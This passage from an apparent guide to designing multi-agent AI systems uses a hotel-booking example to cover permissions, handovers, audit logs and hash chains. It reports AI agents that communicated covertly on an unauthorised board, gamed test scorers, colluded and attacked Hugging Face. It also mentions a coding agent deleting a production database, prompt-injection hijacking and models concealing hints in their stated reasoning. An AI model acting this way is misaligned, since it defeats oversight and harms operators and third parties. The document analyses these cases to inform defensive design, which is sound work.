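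Discussion among agents can itself cause failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to finance. Most of the failures happened because the group didn't correct an error or settled on the wrong answer, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the majority suppressed it. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers and checking the evidence before the group finishes. They studied only failures, so their numbers don't measure how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

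If Lena's team wants several opinions on a hotel, the harness can collect and store each agent's answer before showing it to the others. Any initial disagreement then stays on record even if the agents later agree.

### The case for specialised roles

Specialised agents can still help when parts of a task are separate and can be done in parallel, as in the financial analysis. They can also replace a larger and more expensive model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* compared a coordinator and a few small specialised agents with much larger single models on tool-heavy tasks, and the small agents performed better. Kim and colleagues found that groups struggle on tasks with many tools, but they compared a group with a single agent running the same model, so their finding doesn't directly apply to a choice between one large model and several small ones.

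Telling an agent "you are an accessibility expert" gives it no information about the hotel's lift. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues gave groups of agents and single agents identical prompts for creative tasks, and the single agents produced more varied ideas. If a role consists only of a prompt, the designers should first try giving that prompt to the agent they already have. A separate agent is more useful if it has a database of hotel access surveys, a model trained for the job, or permissions that the others lack.

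Probably the most durable reason to split an agent's work among several agents is that each can have narrower permissions, which remain useful however capable the models become. For example, if an instruction planted on a web page takes over an agent that searches for hotels but has no access to the user's payment card, the agent can recommend a bad hotel but can't pay for it.

### Roles in the prompt and roles in the software

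This protection exists only if software enforces the role, because a written profile, such as those Bădică and colleagues describe in MetaGPT and AutoGen, sets no permissions. Lena's engineers can test the searching agent's role by instructing it to pay for a room. If the payment fails because the agent has no payment tool and no card credential, the role is enforced. If it fails because the model declines, the role exists in name only, and a differently worded request might succeed. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, whereas renaming it "staging assistant" would not have.

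Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a procedure for deriving roles from the work. For the booking assistant it would run as follows:

1. List the jobs: find hotels, pay, confirm the reservation with the hotel, and answer colleagues' questions.
2. For each job, list everything it has to read or change.
3. Put jobs with largely the same list into one role.
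4. Check that no role can reach anything its jobs don't need. If one can, divide it further.

The searching agent has read access to the travel site and receives the dates, the price limit and the words "step-free room". It doesn't need to know which colleague uses a wheelchair. The paying agent receives one approved hotel and one amount. It can use the card but can't browse the web. The confirming agent has the reservation number and the hotel's contact details.

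Tools can undermine a division of permissions among agents. An agent with a general command line might find another agent's card credential in a file, so engineers have to separate the agents' runtime environments as well as their tool lists.

### Separation of duties

Companies have long required that the employee who orders goods is not the one who approves the payment. Under the same separation of duties, an agent that proposes a consequential action should neither authorise it nor certify that it succeeded. If a single agent does all three, one mistake can pass through every step. The agent might propose a hotel in the wrong town, approve the booking because the price is right, and report success because the payment went through.

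Language models don't have to perform the other two duties. For digital actions, Zhu and Cai distinguish between the model's proposal, the harness's policy decision, and the service's final authorisation. In Lena's case, the searching agent proposes a hotel, a program compares the price with the limit and sends unusual cases to her, and the card company accepts or refuses the charge. The confirming agent then asks the hotel whether it has the reservation.

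Whoever authorises an action needs more information than the agent that proposed it had. Zhu and Cai point out that a series of actions can produce a forbidden result even if each one is permitted. In an example from Sterling, two agents share a budget of $100,000. Each checks the budget, finds enough money and pays. One spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, so together they overspend by $5,000. Better models wouldn't prevent this, because each agent reasoned correctly from the information it had.

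Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, prevents it by letting agents only propose changes. Each agent sees its own part of the shared state. A "meta-agent" sees the whole state and is the only component that can change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent can be an ordinary program that checks proposals against a list of rules, such as "total spending never exceeds $100,000". It handles proposals one at a time, so after accepting the $45,000 it would reject the $60,000. It records each decision with the reason.

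Sterling contrasts this with the common practice of asking a language model whether a change is acceptable and then following its answer. Agentic Redux has a mathematical proof that no proposal can break a rule, even if the proposing agent has been hijacked. The proof doesn't protect against badly written rules. For example, "No hotel above €120 a night" would allow a booking for 300 nights. A human supervisor can also approve a change that breaks a rule. Sterling acknowledges that real software has bugs and recommends another layer of monitoring around each agent.

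All this takes time, and many actions don't justify it. If the assistant reserves the wrong meeting room, someone can release it with a click. Payments and cancellations do justify the time, and so would a command to the motorised wall. The wall also needs independent layers of control that act faster than a reviewing model can.

### How independent a reviewer is

When no rule can decide whether a proposal is right, designers often add a second agent to review it. The review helps less when the two agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the paying agent handles 1,000 bookings and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of errors stops 40 of these, leaving 10 wrong bookings, or 1% of the total.

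Now suppose the reviewer shares the first agent's mistake in half of the 50 cases. It approves those 25 errors without hesitation. Of the other 25 it catches 80%, or 20, and misses 5. Altogether 30 errors slip through, or 3% of all bookings, which is three times as many as before. In general,

errors that slip through = e × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

where e is the first agent's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the reviewer also makes, and c is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches.

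A more careful reviewer of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If it caught 99% of the errors it didn't share, about 25 would remain, and an independent reviewer that caught only half of all errors would do equally well. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce the 30 errors to 26 at best.

Agents that share a model or a misleading context tend to make the same mistakes, and Zhu and Cai also list shared tools and search sources as causes. If a stored note wrongly lists a hotel as step-free, using a different model for the review won't correct it. It is more useful to give the reviewer its own evidence, such as a reply from the hotel about the room, and to withhold the first agent's explanation until the reviewer has reached a view.

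Designers also need to test a reviewer on the first agent's real mistakes. The reviewer in this example catches only 20 of 50 real mistakes, or 40%, but it might catch 80% of the obvious mistakes that engineers plant in bookings. The 40% figure is the one that predicts how many wrong bookings will reach the hotel. Collecting real mistakes takes longer, because somebody has to find them without relying on either agent.

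A reviewer can also reject correct bookings. Of the 1,000 bookings, 950 are correct. If the reviewer rejects 10% of these, which is close to what some models did in the PerMIT tests, Lena has to look at 95 needless rejections to stop 20 real errors. That may be acceptable for non-refundable hotels, but it is hardly acceptable for meeting rooms.

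## Sharing information and handing over tasks between agents

Once Lena's team has separate agents for searching, paying and confirming, each agent depends on what the others pass on. The paying agent can't browse the travel site, so its only information about a hotel is what the searching agent reports. A handover transfers a task from one agent or person to another, along with the information and authority needed to do it. If any of that information or authority is missing, an agent can follow its instructions and still do something that nobody permitted.

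### What a handover must carry

The table lists what the paying agent should receive for a hotel in Graz.

| Part | Question | Handover to the paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should be true at the end? | A paid room in Graz for the nights of 14 and 15 April |
| Limits | What makes a result unacceptable? | More than €120 a night, steps, or no refund |
| Current state | What has already happened? | The hotel is holding a room, and nobody has paid |
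| Evidence | How does the sender know? | The hotel's email about the room, and a copy of the rate conditions |
| Authority | Who permitted which action? | Lena permitted one hotel payment of up to €240 |
| Expiry | When does the permission end? | At 18:00 today, or earlier if Lena cancels |
| Answerable person | Who decides doubtful cases and answers for the result? | Lena |

Staying within a spending limit is easy to confuse with having authority to make a purchase. The paying agent could stay under Lena's €240 limit and still pay for a room that Tomas can't enter.

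The receiving agent should also accept the task explicitly, because otherwise each agent may assume that the other is handling it. The sender should then lose the authority it passed on, since otherwise both agents may make the same payment.

### A condition lost on the way

Suppose Lena asks a coordinating agent for a step-free hotel in Graz at up to €120 a night. She adds that the booking must be refundable because the client may move the meeting.

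1. The coordinating agent asks the searching agent for a step-free room at up to €120, and leaves out the refund.
2. The searching agent finds a non-refundable room at €104 a night and passes it to the paying agent as the chosen hotel.
3. The paying agent sees that €208 for two nights is within its limit, and pays.

If the client then moves the meeting, the team loses €208. The coordinating agent made the mistake, but the agent two steps later made the unauthorised payment, without breaking any of the rules it had received. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that errors can cascade this way through chains of services that trust each other.

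Even rare omissions add up. If each of the seven parts has a 98% chance of surviving a handover, and losses are independent, the chance that all seven survive two handovers is 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%.

The harness can prevent much of this by keeping limits in fixed fields, such as "refundable: required", and copying them without involving a model. It can then refuse any payment whose rate conditions don't match them. Fixed fields cover only the limits the designers expected, so the harness should also attach Lena's original message.

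### Messages and shared memory

Agents can send each other this information in messages or keep it in a store that all of them can read. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) traces message formats for software agents to KQML, a language from the early 1990s with operations such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave each message separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the content.

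A message gives the receiving agent a fixed copy of the information, but nothing updates that copy when the facts change. A shared store lets every agent see a change immediately, but it also lets agents overwrite each other's work. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao compare the choice between messages and a shared store to the choice between distributed and shared memory in computers. They observe that most real agent systems combine the two, with private working memory and a few shared items.

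Yu and Zhao also point out that agents lack standard rules for accessing each other's memory. Designers therefore have to decide whether each agent may read an item, add to it or change it. In Lena's team, the searching agent could be allowed to read the price limit and add hotels to a list, while only Lena could change the limit.

### Stale reads and lost updates

Suppose two agents share a note about the Graz trip, and each saves the whole note when it changes something.

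| Time | Train agent | Hotel agent | Shared note afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the note | Reads the note | Arrival 14:10, no hotel |
| 10:01 | Saves a new arrival time | | Arrival 18:40, no hotel |
| 10:02 | | Books a hotel and saves its copy | Arrival 14:10, hotel booked |

The hotel agent acted on information that had changed since the agent read it (a stale read). It then saved its old copy over the new arrival time (a lost update).

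Version numbers prevent the lost update. The store numbers each version of the note, and an agent that saves a change must state which version it read. At 10:02 the hotel agent submits a change based on version 7, but the store already holds version 8 and rejects the change. The agent reads the note again, finds the later arrival time and can ask the hotel about late check-in.

Saving the arrival time and the hotel in separate fields would also have preserved both changes, but nothing would have prompted the hotel agent to read the new time. Yu and Zhao note that conflicts between agents are often contradictions in meaning, which are harder to detect than two writes to the same place. They suggest resolving such conflicts by ranking the sources, comparing timestamps, seeking agreement among agents, or asking a person when the stakes are high.

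### Claims, single writers and task ledgers

A version number can keep agents from overwriting each other's changes to a shared note, but it can't undo a hotel booking that an agent may already have made. If two agents could book the same room or pay the same bill, one of them has to claim the task before acting.

The simplest claim is a lock, which keeps other agents out until its holder releases it. If the holder crashes, the task stays locked, so designers often give claims a time limit. The right limit is hard to choose for agents because their speed varies widely. Suppose a payment usually takes 40 seconds but occasionally takes six minutes. A one-minute claim will sometimes expire while the agent is still paying, and a second agent may then pay as well. A ten-minute claim avoids this but can leave the task idle for up to ten minutes after a crash.

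Numbering the claims reduces the risk. If the first agent holds claim 33 and the second takes over with claim 34, the payment software refuses any later request with number 33. This works only if the software checks the number, because an agent told to respect claims may not do so. The check also can't cancel a payment that the first agent has already sent, so the payment itself needs a fixed identifier that lets the bank or the harness recognise a duplicate.

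A single writer, like the program that handles all proposals in Sterling's Agentic Redux, also prevents lost updates. But a proposal may still rest on old information, so it should identify the version its author read. The single writer can become a bottleneck, or stop all work if it fails.

A task ledger brings this information together in a list of open tasks. For the Graz payment, it might contain:

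| Task | Holder | Claim | State | Effects outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412: pay for the Graz hotel | Paying agent | No. 34, until 10:20 | In progress | Payment P-881 requested at 10:12 |

If the paying agent crashes at 10:13, its replacement can see that a request has gone out and ask the bank about P-881 before paying again. The harness must therefore write the identifier to the ledger before it sends the request.

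These methods have long been used in databases and distributed systems. Yu and Zhao say research on consistency between agents is still rare, and their own post presents an argument without tests. The methods should work for agents wherever ordinary software enforces them, but they can't detect whether two agents' plans contradict each other.

### What MCP and A2A define

When agents and tools come from different companies, they also need a common format for requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give work to another.

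In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), released on 28 July 2026, the core protocol no longer keeps a session between calls, so each request carries the information the server needs to interpret it. If a booking takes several calls, the server can return a reference number, which the model includes in the next call. An agent can pass that number on when it hands over the task, but anyone else who sees the number could try to use it, so the server should check who is using it.

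Over MCP, a tool can also pause for confirmation. The server replies that it needs input, and the application obtains an answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase says it can use this to confirm a query that would delete data, a step that was missing when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. Requests sent over the web now also name the tool in a header, so a gateway could block the searching agent from a payment tool without reading the rest of the request. The gateway would still have to read the rest to check the payment amount.

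A2A assumes that the agent receiving the work is opaque, meaning that the sender can't see its model, memory or tools. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the four objects that the protocol defines:

- An Agent Card states who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it.
- A task has an identifier, a history and a current state.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is something the task produced, such as an itinerary.

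The specification has nine task states. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Two are for tasks the agent has received or is working on, and two are for tasks paused until somebody supplies information or authorisation. The ninth is a placeholder for an unspecified state. An agent can send updates to the client's web address, and Ghumare warns that the client should expect duplicates, so Lena's system shouldn't start a second payment if the "completed" update arrives twice.

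Both protocols make the exchange clearer, but Zhu and Cai stress that neither shows whether an agent is competent or trustworthy.

| What arrives | What it establishes | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| An Agent Card that lists hotel booking | The agent's owner claims that it can book hotels | How well it books them, using test tasks |
| A valid credential | Which account sent the request | Whether the person permitted this particular action |
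| The state "completed" | The other agent reports success | Whether the hotel has the reservation |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page defines "completed" as a task that "has finished successfully", but the agent doing the work sets this state itself. A digital signature on the Agent Card would show that nobody had altered it, but the claims on it could still be false. Sander and colleagues compared nine protocols and list privacy and policy enforcement among the remaining gaps.

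### Tying an agent to the person it acts for

An agent that logs in with Lena's password looks like Lena to the travel site. Nobody can later tell which bookings she made herself, and the team can't shut the agent out without shutting her out too. An account called "travel-bot" identifies the agent but not the person who asked for the booking.

A delegation credential can identify both. For the Graz hotel it could work like this:

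1. The team gives the paying agent its own cryptographic key, which the harness stores outside the model's reach.
2. Lena approves the task. The company's identity service then signs a credential stating that this agent may make one hotel payment of up to €240 on her behalf before 18:00.
3. The harness signs the payment request with the agent's key and attaches the credential.
4. The payment software checks both signatures, the amount and the time, and confirms that Lena hasn't withdrawn her permission.

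If the paying agent passes part of the work to another agent, the identity service issues a second credential that lists everyone in the chain. Each new permission should fit inside the previous one:

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Here A₀ is what Lena permitted, A₁ is what the first agent may do, and A₂ is what the second may do. This applies Ding and colleagues' rule against silently widening authority to a chain of agents.

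According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an A2A agent that needs authorisation can pause its task, and its request then goes back along the chain of agents to someone who can decide. The A2A specification deliberately leaves designers to define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY, which develops identity software, argues that agents need verifiable identities and permissions limited to one task. Limiting permissions matters more for safety, because an agent with broad permissions may find a forbidden way to reach a legitimate goal.

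Several agents may have shortened such a request before it reaches Lena. "Paying agent needs authorisation" gives her too little information, so the harness should show her the hotel, the amount and the refund terms from the original sources. Even a perfect credential can't show that she read these details, or that nobody has hijacked the agent using it.

### How errors and instructions spread

A false entry in a shared store can mislead every agent that reads it, not just one as in a private memory, and copying can make the entry look well supported. For example, the searching agent might wrongly record that a hotel has a lift. The coordinating agent copies this into its plan, and the confirming agent copies it into a summary. A fourth agent finds three entries that agree and treats the lift as established, although all three come from one mistake. The source labels and write checks that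 protect a single memory also help here if every agent keeps the original source when it copies an entry.

An instruction can spread further than a false fact, because agents that follow it may recruit others. The clearest measurements of this come from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

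Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other while it tested their hacking skills. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

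As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

These figures come from one unusual group of agents, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents on the board were often those already trying to cheat, and no comparable group worked without a board, so the 90% doesn't measure how much the messages changed their behaviour. Some agents recognised the activity as wrong and left.

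### What the incident implies for permitted channels

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for itself and other agents found it. If one agent can write to a place and another can read it, designers should therefore treat that place as a communication channel, whatever its intended purpose. In Lena's office, that includes the notes field of the shared calendar. Her engineers can test for such channels by having one agent leave a harmless phrase in each shared system and checking which other agents can read it.

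Removing the messages is not enough. An earlier board disappeared when OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the system that held it, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. The tasks gave agents some of their motive for using the board, since 93% of those they discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Letting agents report a task as impossible would remove one reason to look for help elsewhere, though it might not stop an agent determined to get a passing score. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification.

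OpenAI provides a tool that lets agents communicate when they work on the same task. A permitted channel can limit who takes part and keep every message, but it also needs a rule about who can authorise actions. In one exchange on the board, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve it. If the agents had been working through an execution gate (software outside the model that checks each action), the gate could have ignored the message and checked for a credential from a person.

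The agents also invented their own way of claiming things, using words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner", to avoid interfering with each other. This sometimes worked, but one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help, but a claim on a payment or a machine needs software that can refuse a second agent.

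Someone also has to read the channel and be able to stop the agents. One team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute delay may be acceptable for a hotel search, but a payment or a moving machine would need an automatic stop.

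## Building an action record that others can check

After the client moves the Graz meeting, the hotel keeps the €208, and Mira in accounts wants to know why an agent paid for a non-refundable room. She took no part in the booking, and an agent's account of what it did may be wrong. The action record is good enough if she can find the answer in it without asking the agent.

### From questions to fields

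Mira's questions determine what the harness has to save.

| Question | What the harness saves |
|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The exact input to the model, including handovers and tool results |
| Which memory did it use? | The number and version of each stored entry in that input |
| What did it request? | The tool and the exact values |
| Under whose authority? | The permission, the person who gave it, and its limits |
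| What checks ran? | Each rule, its version and its result |
| What happened? | The service's reply, and confirmation from another source |

She also needs the time and the versions of the agent, the model and the harness. The next table shows a complete record of the Graz payment. It has three log entries because the harness can only add to the log and can't go back to fill in a result.

| Log entry | Field | Content |
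|---|---|---|
| 5127, on 2 April at 10:12:04, before the payment | Agent | Paying agent, version 14, with its model and harness versions |
| | Place in the job | Trace G-1, span 3, caused by span 2 |
| | Input | Full prompt, in a separate store under its fingerprint |
| | Memory | Entry 12, version 2: limit of €120 a night |
| | Request | Pay the hotel €208 as payment P-881, under claim 34 |
| | Authority | Permission 19 from Lena: one hotel payment of up to €240, until 18:00 |
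| | Checks | Policy version 9: amount, expiry and claim number all passed |
| | Decision | Approved |
| 5128, at 10:12:07 | Service's reply | The card company accepted P-881 |
| 5133, at 10:31:40 | Confirmed result | Hotel's email: room reserved for 14 and 15 April, no refund |

The payment was within Lena's permission, and no check concerned refunds. To find out why, Mira has to look further back in the job.

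TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade article for heads of corporate security, lists similar fields. It adds who changed the model or its settings and when, which Mira's questions don't cover. It mentions access permissions for the model as a whole, but not the specific permission behind each action. Its "status" field records whether an action succeeded, but also needs to record who confirmed the success.

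The harness should also record refused requests. If an agent tries six times to book a €900 suite and is refused each time, it spends nothing, but Lena would want to know about the attempts.

### Linking actions across agents

Developers trace requests through large software systems by recording three identifiers for each operation, or span. Every span that follows from the same original request has the same trace identifier. The other two identify the span itself and the span that caused it.

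| Span | Caused by | Agent | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Coordinating agent | Receives Lena's message and plans the job |
| 2 | 1 | Searching agent | Looks for a hotel |
| 3 | 2 | Paying agent | Pays €208 |
| 4 | 3 | Confirming agent | Asks the hotel about the reservation |

Mira starts at span 3 and works backward. The input to span 2 is a request for a step-free room at up to €120, with no mention of a refund. Lena's message at the start of span 1 does mention one, so the coordinating agent left out the condition when it wrote its request. If each agent had kept a separate log, Mira would have had to match the logs by time, which is unreliable when several bookings run at once.

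The harness has to assign these identifiers and pass them on with each request, because an agent that wrote its own could attach its work to somebody else's request. A trace also doesn't show how memories from other traces influenced an action. For example, the assistant booked the Lyon hotel based on a note from five weeks earlier, but the note and the booking belonged to different traces. The memory field links them if each stored memory includes the number of the log entry that created it.

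### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for data about running software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to fields such as the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. With shared names, Mira could search the records of agents from different suppliers in the same way.

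The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status there and no official release. Wang writes from the perspective of a vendor, TrueFoundry, but OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms the new location. The current version names operations for planning, calling a tool and invoking another agent. It also covers MCP calls, so a trace can continue from the agent into the tool's server.

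Field names have changed between versions. According to a history compiled by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls within one process. A search for the old names would miss newer records without warning, so each record should include the version it follows.

A standard trace also records too little for Mira's purpose. It leaves out the text of prompts and replies unless the operator opts in. The main fields identify the agent, the conversation and the model, but a team has to add its own field for the permission for a payment. Engineers who trace software for performance often keep only a sample of the traces, which is enough to measure delays, but the trace of the Graz payment may be among those they discard.

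### Reconstructing a decision and rerunning it

Mira reconstructs the payment by reading what each agent received, produced and caused. If an engineer instead reruns it by sending the same prompt to the model again, the output may differ because models usually choose among likely tokens at random. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since April. Some providers accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes getting the same result with a seed only as "more likely".

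Sterling shows how to replay a run exactly without calling the model. The mathematical description of Agentic Redux puts everything unpredictable into one recorded sequence, ω. This includes model outputs, tool results, human decisions, clock times and the order in which the agents' proposals arrive. With the same starting state and the same ω, a run can take only one course. For the Graz booking, an engineer would:

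1. load the saved state from before Lena's request;
2. run the harness, supplying the recorded response wherever it would call a model or a tool;
3. compare each decision of the execution gate with the log.

A mismatch at the last step would mean that the software didn't follow its own rules or that the log is wrong. The replay can't show why a model produced a particular output, because it only reuses that output.

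Rerunning the model helps answer that question. Mira's colleagues could send the searching agent's prompt 50 times unchanged and 50 times with the word "refundable" restored, using a dummy payment tool. If the agent chose the non-refundable room 46 times without the word and 3 times with it (invented figures), the omission very probably explains the mistake. The result would show how the model tends to behave, which is some evidence about what happened on 2 April but doesn't replace the record.

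Both methods need the prompt as the model received it. Searching the agent's memory again in May could return different entries, even if nobody has edited the memory, because some systems rank entries by age.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the harness should save it when it can. If the paying agent had written, "The handover sets no refund condition, so the cheaper rate is acceptable," Mira would have checked the handover first. Such reasoning is more useful than an explanation requested after the damage, like the one Crane published after the PocketOS deletion, because the model produced it before the action.

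The action record still doesn't prove why the agent acted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets conditions for stated reasoning to count as a faithful explanation, including that the stated steps contributed to the answer and that the text discloses every critical cause. Researchers often test the second condition by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint affected its answer, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models used a hint but stated that they had not seen one.

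Stated reasoning can also mislead by including a mistake that didn't affect the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "silent error corrections", where a model makes a mistake in its written steps but gives an answer that doesn't depend on it. An investigator who found the mistake might take it for the cause of the action.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint doesn't show the reasoning to be false, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. By other measures, much of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful, including more than half of it in some models. When they gave the models more room to write, the share of the reasoning that mentioned the hint rose to as high as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the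 written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it. They don't claim that stated reasoning is always faithful.

Their objection makes the reasoning look incomplete more often than dishonest. That is reassuring about the models but doesn't help Mira much, because a stored note may have caused the payment even if the paying agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task, so a faithfulness percentage measured on a quiz can't be applied to hotel bookings. She can use the reasoning to identify a suspected cause, then change that cause and rerun the prompt to test it.

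### A hash chain, worked through

All this assumes that nobody has changed the record. Suppose Mira's company sells the assistant to other firms. A customer who asks what the agent did would then receive a file from Mira's company, whose own conduct is in question.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good one, changing the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint. A hash chain includes each fingerprint in the next:

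hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Anyone can check the log by recomputing the fingerprints from the beginning and comparing them with the stored ones.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are tedious to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 7, and the log contains payments of €208, €150 and €95.

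- h₁ comes from 7 × 31 + 208 = 425, so it is 425.
- h₂ comes from 425 × 31 + 150 = 13,325, so it is 325.
- h₃ comes from 325 × 31 + 95 = 10,170, so it is 170.

If someone changes the second payment to €120, the recomputed fingerprints are 425, 295 and 240. The file still contains 425, 325 and 170, so the check fails at the second record. (The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing €150 to €1,150 would leave the last three digits, and so the fingerprint, the same.)

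Checking the chain doesn't reveal that the last record has been deleted. Without the €95 payment and its fingerprint, the file contains two records with the fingerprints 425 and 325, which still form a valid chain. To detect the deletion, Mira needs a witness, someone outside the supplier's control who has stored the number of records and the latest fingerprint. The witness has stored "3 records, 170", but the file has two records and its latest fingerprint is 325.

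Finally, suppose the agent made a fourth payment, of €60, that never entered the log. The file and the witness both have three records ending in 170. No calculation on the log can reveal an event that was never recorded there, but Mira could find the payment on the card statement.

| What happened | Fingerprints in the file | Chain alone | Chain with witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment edited | 425, 325, 170 | Detects it | Detects it |
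| Second payment edited and later fingerprints recomputed | 425, 295, 240 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Last payment deleted | 425, 325 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Fourth payment never logged | 425, 325, 170 | Misses it | Misses it |

The second row matters because the formula is public, so anyone who can write to the file can edit a record and recompute everything after it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), a trade-press article about an open-source logging package for agents, says that a chain held by its own operator proves that nobody altered a record. That claim is too strong. The article itself notes that the operator can delete an embarrassing day's records and reseal the chain, and the operator can alter a record in the same way. Halo-record's developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in the argument for witnesses, but the argument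 follows from how the chain is computed.

A witness protects only the records covered by the fingerprints it has stored. If it stores the latest fingerprint every hour, someone can rewrite the records added since then until it stores the next one. For payments, the harness could send each new fingerprint to the witness immediately.

### Merkle trees and signing keys

Checking a chain requires all the records that follow the one in question, including other people's. If Tomas wants to verify the record of his own booking, he shouldn't have to read his colleagues' travel plans. A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four records:

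a = H(record₁), b = H(record₂), c = H(record₃), d = H(record₄)

e = H(a || b), f = H(c || d), root = H(e || f)

The witness stores the root. If Tomas's booking is the third record, he receives that record with the fingerprints d and e. He computes c from the record, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares his result with the witness's copy. He never sees the other three records. The number of fingerprints he needs grows slowly, from two for four records to at most 15 for 24,000. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same structure.

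A digital signature on the root shows who vouched for it but, as with a signed Agent Card, doesn't prove that the contents are true. The signing key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as in a separate service that accepts new records but has no function for changing old ones. Otherwise a hijacked agent could sign a false log. A person who steals the key can also sign a false log, but can't change the root that the witness already has.

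### Logging at the execution gate

The best way to prevent unlogged actions is to make the execution gate the agent's only way to act. The gate should hold the card credential and write its log entry before it sends a payment. If it can't write to the log, it shouldn't pay. This reduces availability, since a full disk would stop all bookings. As with the task ledger, writing first means that a crash can't leave a payment without a record, though it can leave a request without a reply, which an engineer can investigate.

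Halo-record runs inside the agent's software and records the tool calls, model calls and approvals that pass through it. This makes it easy to add, but it misses calls that take another route. The PocketOS agent used a token that gave it direct access to the hosting company, so a logger in one set of tools could easily have missed the deletion. For payments, comparing the log with the card statement every week would expose such gaps. For a machine, the log has to be compared with sensor measurements.

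### Springdrift's append-only log

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system built around such records. The system keeps its memory in ten stores that it only adds to. It finds its current state by replaying all the additions in order, so an engineer can trace any stored fact to the cycle of work that created it. A separate log records every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation as a tree, much like the spans in the Graz booking.

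The log for one cycle on 28 March records that the input passed the safety check with a score of 0.00 and that the software classified the request as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. It also records six model calls and five tool calls over 56 seconds. According to Brady, an investigator could reconstruct all of this from the files without access to the running system. The paper's walkthrough describes this as the cycle in which the agent diagnosed a fault in its own logging, but elsewhere the paper dates that diagnosis to 15 March. Readers would need the logs to determine which date is right, and Brady promises to publish them in redacted form.

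The design can still leave out part of what the agent saw. Springdrift lowers its confidence in a stored fact as time passes:

cₜ = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

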